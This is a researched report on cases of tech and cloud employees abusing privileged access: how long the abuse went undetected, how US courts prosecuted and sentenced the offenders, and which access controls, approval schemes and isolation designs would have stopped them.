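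Users may learn of an abuse much later than the company does. Twitter emailed Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, on 17 February 2016 to say that a "bug" had exposed his details and that another account had viewed his email address and phone number, BuzzFeed News reported. The email did not mention an employee. Abdulaziz believes that he is the critic in Canada whom Wu calls "Twitter User-9", but BuzzFeed News could not confirm his claim. If he is right, Alzabarah first accessed his Twitter account on 19 June 2015, eight months before the email.

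### How the wider data compare

No large dataset specifically measures abuse of privileged access by cloud and technology provider staff, but some cover closely related misconduct. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, with medians of 8 months for ordinary employees and 23 months for owners and executives.

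The figure for ordinary employees is at the upper end of the four to eight months for the middle case in the table. This may be a coincidence, because nine in ten of the frauds involved stealing or misusing an employer's money or property, which leaves gaps in the accounts that an auditor can find. Reading a former girlfriend's messages leaves no such gaps and would not count as fraud under this definition.

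ACFE found that tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Automated monitoring of transactions or data uncovered about 3 per cent. Those frauds were found after a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for tips and 24 for cases in which the police notified the organisation. More monitoring would not necessarily bring the other cases down to 7 months, because software probably catches the frauds that are easiest to spot early.

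The delay was much longer in Carnegie Mellon's research. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), which shares its title with the earlier sabotage study, examined fraud in US financial services. The frauds went on for an average of 32 months before they were detected, according to the university's *Managing The Insider Threat* (2013). The sample was small, with 67 cases by insiders and 13 by outsiders, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

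Employees who had no privileged access or technical role committed nearly 93 per cent of the frauds, according to SecurityWeek. The 32-month figure is therefore weak evidence of how long abuse by site reliability engineers goes unnoticed. It is more relevant to support agents, who also have limited access and can do harm by using it repeatedly, though the agents at Coinbase were discovered much faster.

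Verizon's figures are better for judging how much misuse organisations find than how long it lasts. Its 2026 report uses data from almost a hundred contributors on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It classes 766 of these breaches as "privilege misuse", just under 4 per cent, compared with nearly 8 per cent in its 2024 report. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised, so the deletions at Cisco would not count.

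Verizon's misuse category includes a lot of behaviour that is careless or impatient rather than predatory. Convenience was a motive in 60 per cent of these breaches, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Verizon attributes part of the decline in misuse's share of all breaches to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect insiders. A rise in other kinds of breach would also lower the share, so the decline does not show that staff have become more honest.

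All of these sources have some interest in the subject. The fraud examiners' association represents people who investigate fraud, and its members supplied the cases. Verizon sells security services, and some of its contributors specialise in preventing data loss or analysing staff behaviour. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the 2012 fraud study, so commercial motives are less of a concern there, but government funding does not make the sample more typical.

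### The cases that are missing

The wider data, like the known cases, leave out abuse that went unnoticed and much of what companies handled quietly. A former Twitter executive told BuzzFeed News that the general counsel had called the affair a crazy thing that had happened and added, "You can never talk about it." The executive said no rank-and-file employees had heard of it. Twitter's case might well be missing from the table without the FBI's investigation and the press coverage.

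Such silence may be common. Organisations referred only 54 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's sample to the police. Among those that did not, about half cited internal discipline and about a third cited fear of bad publicity. The share referred could be lower for snooping, because the company has often lost no money and needs to keep its users' trust.

Academic samples also consist mostly of prosecuted cases. All but one of the 67 insider cases in the 2012 fraud study ended in a conviction, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the sabotage study by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT, 90 per cent of the insiders faced criminal charges. An employee whom a manager caught and dismissed but never reported was unlikely to appear in either sample.

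The effect on time to discovery is harder to work out. Leaving out abuse that nobody has found yet makes delays look too short, especially in recent years. If an engineer had started in 2023 to do what Ruiz did, and colleagues took as long to notice, the case would not appear until about 2029. The short times for 2025 and 2026 in the table are therefore no evidence that companies are discovering abuse faster.

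Prosecutors and reporters prefer serious cases, which creates a bias in the other direction because harm tends to grow with time. In ACFE's data, frauds that organisations caught within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while those that ran for more than five years had one of more than $1.1 million. A support agent who looked up one neighbour and lost the job a week later is unlikely to make the news, so brief abuses are also under-represented. The first bias is probably stronger for snooping, which can continue for years without causing the company a loss it would notice.

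## What happened to the perpetrators in court?

US prosecutors can fairly easily charge someone with hacking who enters a company's systems after leaving it. Hacking charges are harder to bring against a current worker who misuses access the employer gave them, so prosecutors have often used laws on fraud, trade secrets and foreign agents instead. In the well-documented cases, they have convicted most of the people they brought to court. Sentences range from home detention for Reyes Daniel Ruiz, the Yahoo engineer, to six years in prison for Nickolas Sharp of Ubiquiti.

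### What counts as unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against computer misuse. It criminalizes obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization", as an outsider would, or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", as an insider would. The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

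For years, courts disagreed about whether the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covered a worker who is allowed to open customer records to answer complaints but opens one to look up a former girlfriend. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), the federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld the conviction of a Social Security Administration employee who had broken agency policy by looking up women he knew. The appeals courts covering California and New York later rejected that reading of the law.

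The Supreme Court settled most of the dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the phrase covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits, such as particular files or databases, but not people who have permission to access the information and do so for an improper reason. She described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", and warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as sending a personal email from a work computer.

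Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that permission ordinarily depends on purpose. A parking valet, for example, may drive a customer's car to a space but not take it for a joyride. His view is closer to how most people would judge a Facebook engineer who tracks a woman to her hotel. The majority was worried about the other people the same wording would cover.

In a footnote to the Court's opinion, Barrett declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can put information off limits or whether a contract or written policy can too. The question matters here because Google, Ring and Twitter all had rules against the conduct but much weaker technical limits.

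If only technical barriers count, whether a crime took place partly depends on a company's permission settings. According to the FTC, the man accused of spying on women through Ring's cameras used only access that the company's systems allowed him. Ahmad Abouammo likewise looked up a Saudi dissident with a tool he had been given for his job at Twitter. Giving staff unrestricted access makes abuse easier and may also make it harder to prosecute.

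Ruiz pleaded guilty before *Van Buren* was decided, but the ruling would probably not have helped him, because he cracked passwords and entered accounts at other companies, where he had no access rights.

Cases against former workers are simpler because their permission ended with the job. Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh had left Cisco five months before he deleted its virtual machines. Muneeb Akhter's case was less clear because Opexus had just dismissed him but had not cut his connection. However, an employer can withdraw permission by saying so, even if it has not blocked access. In its second ruling in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that former employees whose access the employer had revoked acted without authorisation even when they used a current employee's valid password. Akhter pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide whether his open connection made a difference.

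The Act also has a separate provision that covers deletion, which applies to anyone who sends a command and intentionally causes damage without authorisation. It can apply to someone who had permission to log in, as long as he had no permission to do the damage. Sharp could therefore plead guilty in 2023, after *Van Buren*, to damaging a protected computer, even though he was a serving administrator with valid access when he did it. The Act defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, which includes tampering with logs but not simply reading a file. A current worker who only views data that the system lets him access may therefore fall outside the CFAA altogether.

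### The other laws prosecutors use

Wire fraud is the usual alternative. It covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications, and courts have long treated a company's confidential information as property. It carries up to 20 years in prison, whereas most CFAA offences carry between one and ten years for a first offender. A related offence, honest-services fraud, covers employees who betray their duty to an employer, but the Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks in 2010.

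Prosecutors have used other laws for particular kinds of insider. They charged the two Twitter employees with acting as agents of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. They charged the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, under the law against intercepting conversations. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding with trade secret theft and economic espionage and did not use the CFAA. That was probably sensible, because Ding's lawyers said a very large number of Google's workers could open many of the same documents.

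Each of these charges requires more than improperly viewing data: a bribe, a foreign government's involvement, a valuable secret or the use of a microphone. The case of an engineer who reads an ex-girlfriend's messages out of jealousy may involve none of these. Stalking and harassment laws could apply if he then used what he read against her. Some state laws also go further than the CFAA. California punishes people who knowingly access a computer and take or use data without permission, and in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) the Ninth Circuit held that this can include people with a valid login.

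The public record shows no charges against David Barksdale, the engineer Google dismissed in 2010. The law did not clearly rule out a prosecution, since the meaning of the CFAA was still unsettled and his alleged threats to call a teenager's girlfriend might have supported a harassment case. But Google did not go to the police, and none of the families is known to have done so. The usual five-year limit on federal charges would have run out in 2015. The 52 people Facebook reportedly fired and the man at Ring also appear not to have faced criminal cases.

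### The sentences

Before sentencing, a federal judge calculates a Guidelines range, an advisory range of prison terms based on points for the offence and on the defendant's criminal record. The judge may go above or below it but must explain why. A dash in the table means prosecutors' announcements of the outcome did not include the range.

| Defendant | Convicted of | Outcome | Guidelines range | Sentence |
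|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh (Cisco) | Unauthorised access that recklessly caused damage | Guilty plea, 2020 | – | 24 months and a $15,000 fine |
| Ruiz (Yahoo) | One count of computer intrusion | Guilty plea, 2019 | – | Five years' probation, including a year of home detention |
| Sharp (Ubiquiti) | Intentional damage, wire fraud, lying to the FBI | Guilty plea, 2023 | – | 72 months |
| Abouammo (Twitter) | Acting as a foreign agent, fraud, money laundering, falsifying a record | Jury verdict, 2022; falsification charge brought in the wrong place | – | 42 months, since set aside |
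| Thompson (Capital One; an outsider) | Wire fraud and computer crimes | Jury verdict, 2022 | 135–168 months | Time served, with three years of home confinement |
| Ding (Google) | Seven counts of trade secret theft | Jury verdict, 2026; seven espionage counts overturned; he is appealing | – | One year less a day |
| Muneeb Akhter (Opexus) | Two counts of computer fraud, two of wire fraud | Guilty plea, April 2026 | – | None announced |
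| Sohaib Akhter (Opexus) | Conspiracy, password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm | Jury verdict, May 2026 | – | None announced |

The court had set Sohaib Akhter's sentencing for 9 September 2026, but no result appears to be public. A US Department of Justice page last updated in July lists the December hearing but none in September, so the court may already have moved Sohaib's date by then, or the page may cover only Muneeb. After the trial, the department put Sohaib's maximum sentence at 21 years, of which 15 are for the firearm offence and six for the computer-related offences.

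Ramesh's two-year sentence looks lenient for an outage that cost Cisco about $2.4 million, and a rough calculation under the Sentencing Guidelines suggests the same. His offence starts at 6 points, a loss of that size adds 16, and an early guilty plea usually takes off 3. For a first offender with the resulting 19 points, the recommended range is 30 to 37 months. The court may have used a different loss figure or made other adjustments.

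Sharp's sentence was three times as long. He had tried to extort his employer, published some of its files, tried to frame colleagues and lied to the FBI. A similar case outside the provider sector led to a shorter sentence. Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, locked the company's other administrators out of their systems and demanded 20 bitcoin. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 32 months. Both men were still working as administrators when they posed as outside hackers, and neither received a ransom. Rhyne asked for less than Sharp and is not known to have given the press a false story, as Sharp did. Those differences could explain a good part of the 40-month gap, though two judges given the same facts might also have disagreed by a year or more.

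Ruiz broke into about 6,000 accounts and kept intimate pictures of people he knew, but he avoided prison. His prompt admission helped him, and so did the way the Sentencing Guidelines measure harm. Most of the points for this kind of crime come from financial loss, and copying private photographs may cause the victims none. The Guidelines add two points when a computer offender intends to obtain personal information, regardless of how many accounts he breaks into.

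### Paige Thompson's sentence

Thompson's calculation shows how much depends on the loss. She started at 7 points, the base level for wire fraud. The court put the loss above $25 million but not above $65 million, which added 22. Further additions of 2, 2 and 4 reflected features such as the number of victims and the intentional damage to computers. Two deductions of 2, probably for accepting responsibility and for having no earlier record, left 33:

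7 + 22 + 2 + 2 + 4 − 2 − 2 = 33

For a first offender, 33 points means a sentencing range of 135 to 168 months, or about 11 to 14 years. Without the 22 points for loss, Thompson would have had 11 points and a range of 8 to 14 months. With prosecutors' later loss figure of more than $250 million, she would have had at least 39 points and a range starting at 262 months. Only the loss figure differs between these calculations. Thompson sold nothing, and most of the loss was what the breach cost her victims.

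In October 2022, Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced Paige Thompson to time served, which was about three months, and five years of probation. He gave great weight to her mental health and to how hard prison would be for her as a transgender woman. Prosecutors appealed, and in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit vacated the sentence as unreasonably lenient. It held that Lasnik had put too much emphasis on her personal history and too little on the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others.

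Lasnik gave her essentially the same sentence that November. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, he admitted to a "poor job of articulating the reasons" the first time and then went through each factor the law requires him to consider. He ordered time served, five years of supervised release with three in home confinement, and 250 hours of community service. He also kept the order to repay $40.7 million, which will leave her living from one pay cheque to the next until she retires.

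For the second decision, Lasnik could consider Thompson's three years under supervision. She had not reoffended, though she had complied poorly with her probation at times. He also noted that she had made no money from the stolen data and had told someone who was able to alert Capital One. A newer concern was that a presidential order on transgender prisoners made it uncertain whether she would receive proper medical care in prison.

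His description of the crime is less convincing. He wrote that she had acted "in a situational way" while unemployed and very depressed. Her circumstances may explain why she started, but the scanning, the thefts from other organisations and the cryptocurrency mining took planning over several months.

Prosecutors had again asked for 84 months, CyberScoop reported. That was more than four years below the bottom of the Guidelines range, so neither side sought a sentence within it. They disagreed about whether she should go to prison at all. No ruling on a second appeal appears to be public.

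### Abouammo and the wrong courthouse

The Ninth Circuit upheld all six of Abouammo's convictions in 2024 but set aside his 42-month sentence and sent the case back for resentencing. He then appealed one of the convictions, for falsifying a record, to the Supreme Court.

The Constitution requires prosecutors to try a crime where the defendant committed it. Abouammo wrote his false invoice at home in Seattle, but prosecutors charged him in San Francisco, where the investigation was based, arguing that he had meant to obstruct the investigation there. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that any effects in northern California "were not elements of his crime", Bloomberg Government reported. The offence was complete once he had made the false document intending to mislead the agents, wherever they worked.

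The ruling concerned where Abouammo was tried, not whether the invoice was genuine. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Smith v. United States*, prosecutors may usually retry a defendant whose first trial was held in the wrong place. They would have to retry Abouammo in Seattle, and because he wrote the invoice in 2018, they would also need an exception to the five-year limit for bringing charges.

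The other five convictions still stand, including the one for acting as a Saudi agent, and they cover the conduct that mattered to Twitter's users. The new sentence will have to leave out the invoice, which may shorten it, but the court could still impose a similar term for the remaining convictions. Ali Alzabarah, who allegedly accessed far more accounts, has not appeared in court. He is unlikely to while he stays in Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

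### Why Ding's espionage convictions fell

For each of the seven categories of Google documents, prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage, according to Courthouse News. Both counts covered the same copying, but for espionage prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10, Reuters reported.

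Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier interpreted the espionage law in the prosecution's favour. According to Courthouse News, he ruled that Ding could be guilty even if no foreign government had sponsored the theft and Ding had not passed the secrets to anyone. Prosecutors still had to prove Ding's state of mind.

The timing of the evidence was a problem for the espionage case. Ding finished the main uploads in May 2023, but most of the evidence about his plans for China came from later that year. At a hearing after the trial, Judge Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding had meant to benefit a Chinese state body when he uploaded files that spring, Courthouse News reported. In June 2026 the judge denied him a new trial but postponed deciding the espionage question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

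The judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. In his order, quoted by MLex, he found no sign that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. At most, the evidence showed what Ding had come to intend between September and December 2023. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) observed that two points worked together for the defence: the timing was wrong, and Ding's ineptitude made a deliberate plan to help a state harder to believe.

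The jury had convicted Ding on all 14 counts, knowing that he had applied to a Chinese government talent programme and hoped to sell to state-owned companies. A judge may overturn such a verdict only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Prosecutors can appeal against the acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Because the jury has already given its verdict, a higher court could restore it without another trial. Chhabria's reasoning on the dates is hard to fault for the uploads, but more open to argument for December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

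On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Miller writes for a specialist legal service and is perhaps more reliable. Ding has appealed against his conviction.

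Ding's sentence may have been deliberately set a day short of a year. Under US immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of a year or more counts as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation much harder to fight, and Ding is a Chinese citizen. The shorter term also disadvantages him, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year.

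The sentences in two other insider thefts suggest that judges consider whether the stolen material was passed on. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project before he joined Uber, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and received 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He also had to pay about $756,000 in restitution, four times as much as Ding. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, sold components for hacking tools to a Russian broker. He received 87 months and had to give up $1.3 million, a house and his luxury watches, the US Department of Justice announced. Nobody proved that Ding had handed anything over, as Williams had. If that difference explains Ding's sentence, insiders whose employers catch them before they pass anything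 on can expect much lighter punishment.

### Do the sentences deter anyone?

Thompson's prosecutors argued that home confinement would not deter others from similar crimes, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that probation alone did not meet that aim. Lasnik accepted the court's view but decided that other considerations outweighed it in what he called a "unique case". But most defendants can point to something unusual in their lives, and a potential offender who reads the news will notice the outcome more readily than the reasons.

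In principle, the case for long sentences is stronger for engineers than for many other criminals. Sharp had a highly paid job to lose and planned his crime carefully enough to weigh the risks. But the same facts weaken the case for very long terms, because a conviction, the end of a career and a large debt may already be most of the punishment for someone in his position, and raising the prison term from three years to six may add little. Even the end of a career is not certain, since Ruiz reportedly soon found another job in the industry.

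Prison did not deter the Akhter brothers, who had both served terms for computer crimes before Opexus hired them. Thompson, who served three months, had not reoffended after three years. These cases do not show that prison makes people more likely to reoffend. The Akhters are well known because they reoffended, and former offenders who stay out of trouble do not make the news. Thompson was also under close supervision during the years that Lasnik counted in her favour.

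Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. That likelihood seems low in these cases, since much of the abuse went unnoticed for a long time. Even perpetrators who were caught were often only quietly dismissed.

US sentences probably do least to deter the workers who are easiest to bribe, since a support agent in Indore or Manila is more likely to worry about the local police than about a judge in New York. In the Amazon bribery case, US prosecutors instead prosecuted the consultants who arranged or paid for the bribes. Prosecuting such buyers may deter more abuse than pursuing each worker, because one buyer can recruit many agents and is more likely to live within reach of US prosecutors.

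## Which safeguards would have stopped these cases?

Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions would probably have stopped more of these cases than any other safeguard, provided that software enforced the requirement and the approver understood the request. Both conditions are hard to meet. Removing access that staff do not need is easier, and that alone would have prevented much of the snooping at Facebook and Ring. The most advanced designs, which keep a cloud company's own engineers out of customers' machines, would have made no difference in any of the known cases.

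### Removing access that nobody needs

Under role-based access control, a company gives employees only the permissions their jobs require. It also has to remove permissions when someone changes jobs, because otherwise they accumulate, as Ali Alzabarah's seem to have done at Twitter.

The number of people with access matters even if nearly all of them are careful and honest. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk about Google's live systems, illustrates this with accidents. A service needs about 14 site reliability engineers to keep someone on call, so 100 services need about 1,400. If each engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4 per cent, for a single team, and 1 − 0.999^1400, or about 75 per cent, for all 1,400 engineers.

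Facebook dismissed about 31 people a year for deliberately misusing user data, out of the 16,000 who could open it. If only 1,000 had had access and had misused it at the same rate, the company would have dismissed about two a year.

Companies can also test whether their roles grant too much access. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, recommends describing what each job needs, then trying actions such as bulk reading or deletion with that job's permissions to see whether the system refuses. At Ring, such a test would quickly have shown that any employee could play a stranger's bedroom recordings. At Capital One, it would have shown that a firewall could read credit card applications. Correcting that would have stopped Paige Thompson from stealing those files, even though she was an outsider.

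Role limits do much less to stop abuse by people whose work requires the access, such as Google's SREs and Coinbase's support agents. In Ahmad Abouammo's case, Twitter could only have narrowed what its lookup tool displayed.

### Temporary access tied to a ticket

Just-in-time access is for people who need a permission only occasionally. At Google, many engineers are "eligible" for powerful roles but don't hold the privileges day to day. To get them, an engineer gives a business reason and another authorised person approves the request. The access then usually expires in less than a day. Under such a system, Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh would probably have had no access left five months after leaving Cisco.

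The reason for access is more useful as a ticket number than as a typed explanation, because software can check a ticket number. Barrett and colleagues describe how a program can confirm that the payment details an agent opened belong to the customer who raised the case. This check would have caught the man at Ring, since the women he watched had not asked for help. It would also have limited the thefts at Coinbase. An agent who handled, say, 40 customers a day could have photographed 40 accounts without raising suspicion, but not 200.

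The person who wants the data may be able to create the ticket that justifies access to it. An engineer can report a bug that does not exist, and an outsider can also create a ticket. Abouammo could have attached Bader Binasaker's dossier on @mujtahidd to his later lookups of that account as a genuine complaint. That would have explained why he opened the account, but not why he opened it so many times.

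### Approval and reviewed automation

Google combines multi-party approval with tools that keep engineers from accessing live systems directly. An engineer sends a command to a "safe proxy", a program that has the access and will run only certain commands. Harmless commands, such as listing a service's memory use, run immediately. For risky ones, such as deleting data, an approval service notifies the people allowed to decide, and the proxy runs the command only after one of them agrees. The proxy also records who requested what, when and why.

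The proxies are part of Zero Touch Prod, a wider set of Google rules under which every change to a live system must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency route. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that Google's mandatory code review is not enough alone, because an engineer could still switch off a service or restore an old version with a known security flaw.

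A second person's approval would probably have stopped the deletions at Cisco, but only if the cloud account itself had required it. If only Cisco's own deployment tools had required it, someone with a valid access key could have bypassed them. At Opexus, the choice of approver would have mattered too, because Muneeb Akhter's twin brother worked there and had already looked up a password for him.

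Automated safeguards can reduce the damage even when no person blocks the command. Google's safety checks can prevent an engineer from stopping a service that still has users, and rate limits prevent a change from reaching every machine at once. Muneeb allegedly deleted about 96 databases in 56 minutes. A limit of five an hour would have left about 90 intact after the first hour, giving someone time to notice. A rate limit would also have interrupted Alzabarah, who allegedly looked up about 5,500 Twitter users in a single day, but not Abouammo, who looked up only a handful.

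Two of the cases at AI developers involved changes that a colleague should have reviewed. Under Google's approach, xAI's system would have automatically blocked the unreviewed instructions for Grok. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance would have been harder to prevent this way. ByteDance says Tian Keyu disrupted a research project, and Google lets some work run without mandatory review because it says review can slow down early development and experiments.

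Google's own engineers studied a sample of past outages and estimated that Zero Touch Prod's rules could have prevented or softened about 13 per cent of those in scope, saving more than the rules cost to adopt. The estimate covers outages, many of which begin with a typing mistake, and not spying. In June 2026 Google said that most of its production services used the strictest settings and that it kept a register of exceptions.

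Even perfect control of live systems would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who copied documents his job allowed him to open. He began uploading them more than two years after Czapiński and Wolafka's talk.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

An approver who does not understand a request adds little protection. Microsoft's support for the US Defense Department raised this problem on a large scale. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped to maintain the department's cloud systems for nearly a decade, although the department's rules allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle the sensitive data involved. Microsoft dealt with this restriction by hiring "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer in China joined an escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort entered into the government's system.

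Escorting is stricter in principle than ordinary approval, because the engineer never touches the system. But many escorts could not judge what they were entering. A contractor advertised the job at pay from $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and specific technical skills only preferred. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one current escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the arrangement, agreed that escorts would not recognise a malicious program with an innocent name. He also said the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that escorting at least provided a recording and a witness.

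Microsoft replied that its staff abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems and that escorts received specific training. It also cited automated code reviews and an internal check called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviews requests. The company said it had told the government about the escorts, but a security plan it submitted in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, mentioned neither foreign engineers nor operations in China.

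ProPublica's reporting is good evidence that the safeguard was weak, but it did not show that any engineer had spied or otherwise abused the arrangement. ProPublica reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened an investigation in August 2025 into whether Microsoft's China-based staff had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit. In a podcast about a year after the original story, ProPublica said the Pentagon would not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

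Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on the Defense Department's systems within days of the first report. A law signed in December 2025 now bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from accessing the Pentagon's cloud systems. The department's September 2025 requirements are more useful for supervised access in general. According to ProPublica, they require escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise and logs to identify both the escort and the engineer. Location rules would not have helped in most of the other cases, since Nickolas Sharp, for example, lived in Oregon and Alzabarah worked in San Francisco.

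### Letting customers watch and refuse

Customers have more reason than the provider's managers to notice improper access to their data. Google Cloud's Access Transparency gives them a log of what Google staff opened, when and why. The log also shows the staff member's location, employer and job category, according to Google's *Overview of Access Transparency*.

A second product, Google's Access Approval, lets customers refuse access by provider staff. Google's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that staff must wait for a customer's administrator to approve a signed request, and that the customer can later revoke the approval. Microsoft sells a similar product called Customer Lockbox, which is separate from the internal Lockbox check used with the escorts.

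Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists access that the log omits, including access that the law forbids Google to disclose and access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code several people have reviewed. The approval step has a larger exception. During an urgent outage, Google's system can approve a request on the customer's behalf and record that it did so. This exception does not apply to customers with certain European data-control products, and others can avoid it by requiring their own key for each approval.

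These products are for businesses, while most of the known snooping took place at consumer services. The consent rule Ring later adopted would have stopped the man who watched at least 81 women. Coinbase could similarly have limited agents to the accounts of customers who had contacted support.

Consent would have been harder to apply at Twitter, because a company investigating an impersonation complaint cannot reasonably ask the accused user for permission. A log visible to users might still have helped. If the owner of @mujtahidd had seen in December 2014 that a media partnerships manager had opened the account, they could have questioned it months before Alzabarah's alleged lookups. But real fraudsters could also see from the log that the company was investigating them, so a provider would have to delay some entries, and a dishonest employee might be able to delay an entry by labeling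 the lookup as fraud work.

### Designs that shut the operator out

AWS says its Nitro System gives its staff no route to customers' data, rather than supervising their access, and it paid the British security firm NCC Group to review this claim. In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of the firm's report, Redford and Kuan (2023) found no gap in the design that would undermine the claim. They also found that the design had no emergency procedure for bypassing its protections, and that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

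NCC Group's review of the AWS Nitro System was narrower than its conclusions suggest. Redford and Kuan relied mostly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's documents. They did no hands-on testing, did not assess the hypervisor or physical security, and said they could not confirm that AWS had built the system as designed. In the AWS announcement *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori says that NCC Group "affirmed our claims", but it affirmed them only for the system's design.

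AWS has since addressed part of what the review left out. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the company has mathematically proved that a component of its newest hypervisor keeps virtual machines separate from one another and from AWS staff. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into a runnable program, work correctly. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

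Such inspection is valuable only if a bad result has consequences. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that the US government approved a major Microsoft cloud product even though its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, since Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected data moving between servers.

Nitro would not have changed the outcome of any known case. Cisco, Capital One and Ubiquiti all used AWS, but Ramesh, Thompson and Sharp acted through the customers' own accounts or credentials. There are no known cases of AWS staff reading a virtual machine's memory. That might be because the design works, because such abuse is rare everywhere, or because nobody has detected it.

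Confidential computing would not have helped these victims either. It protects a virtual machine from whoever runs the host, but the staff who abused their access at Gmail, Twitter and Yahoo ran the services themselves, which have to read users' data to work. It is more useful to a business that rents machines and does not trust the cloud company's administrators.

Even then, someone with physical access to the server may be able to attack the hardware. NCC Group's review left out physical attacks and AWS's proof assumes the hardware can be trusted, so neither rules this out. Google tries to reduce the risk by hardening its machines and letting technicians access one only for an assigned task.

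### Backups and background checks

Delayed deletion and separate backups would have limited the harm at Opexus and might have cut Cisco's outage from two weeks to hours. At Ubiquiti, only separate copies of the logs would have helped, by preserving evidence.

Background checks would clearly have mattered in only one case, that of the Akhter brothers at Opexus. Little in the public record suggests that the other offenders had past misconduct that an employer could have found. In the case of the digital escorts, a clearance was evidence that someone was trustworthy, but it did not show that the person could recognise a harmful command.

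### What the safeguards cost

The most obvious drawback is slower repair. In an older technical reference for Access Approval, Google warned that support response times "may be dramatically increased" and that its service guarantees would not cover any resulting disruption. It advised customers who needed rapid support not to use the product. Google also stops its most sensitive services from saving a copy of their memory when they crash, because the copy could contain powerful keys. This makes it harder for engineers to trace the fault.

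For this reason, most companies keep an emergency override. Czapiński and Wolafka describe several at Google. If the approval service fails, an engineer can give a reason and ask to act alone, and this request should alert the security team. If the proxy fails, the engineer can request temporary direct access. Google also stores special keys offline in case its engineers lock themselves out, and says this is the only situation in which one person can open a direct command session on a production machine without approval.

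An override leaves a record, but the record may be poor. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many methods of recording a session, and that even a complete transcript can be hard to audit. AWS chose to have no override for Nitro. That suits a host that AWS can replace, but a company that has locked itself out of its only database may have nothing to replace it with.

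Approvers can also stop reading requests carefully when they receive dozens of reasonable ones a day. The supervisor at Ring dismissed even a direct warning because opening many accounts seemed normal. Google reduces the number of requests by automating routine work. For its most sensitive services, so few requests remain that a security team can examine each one afterwards.

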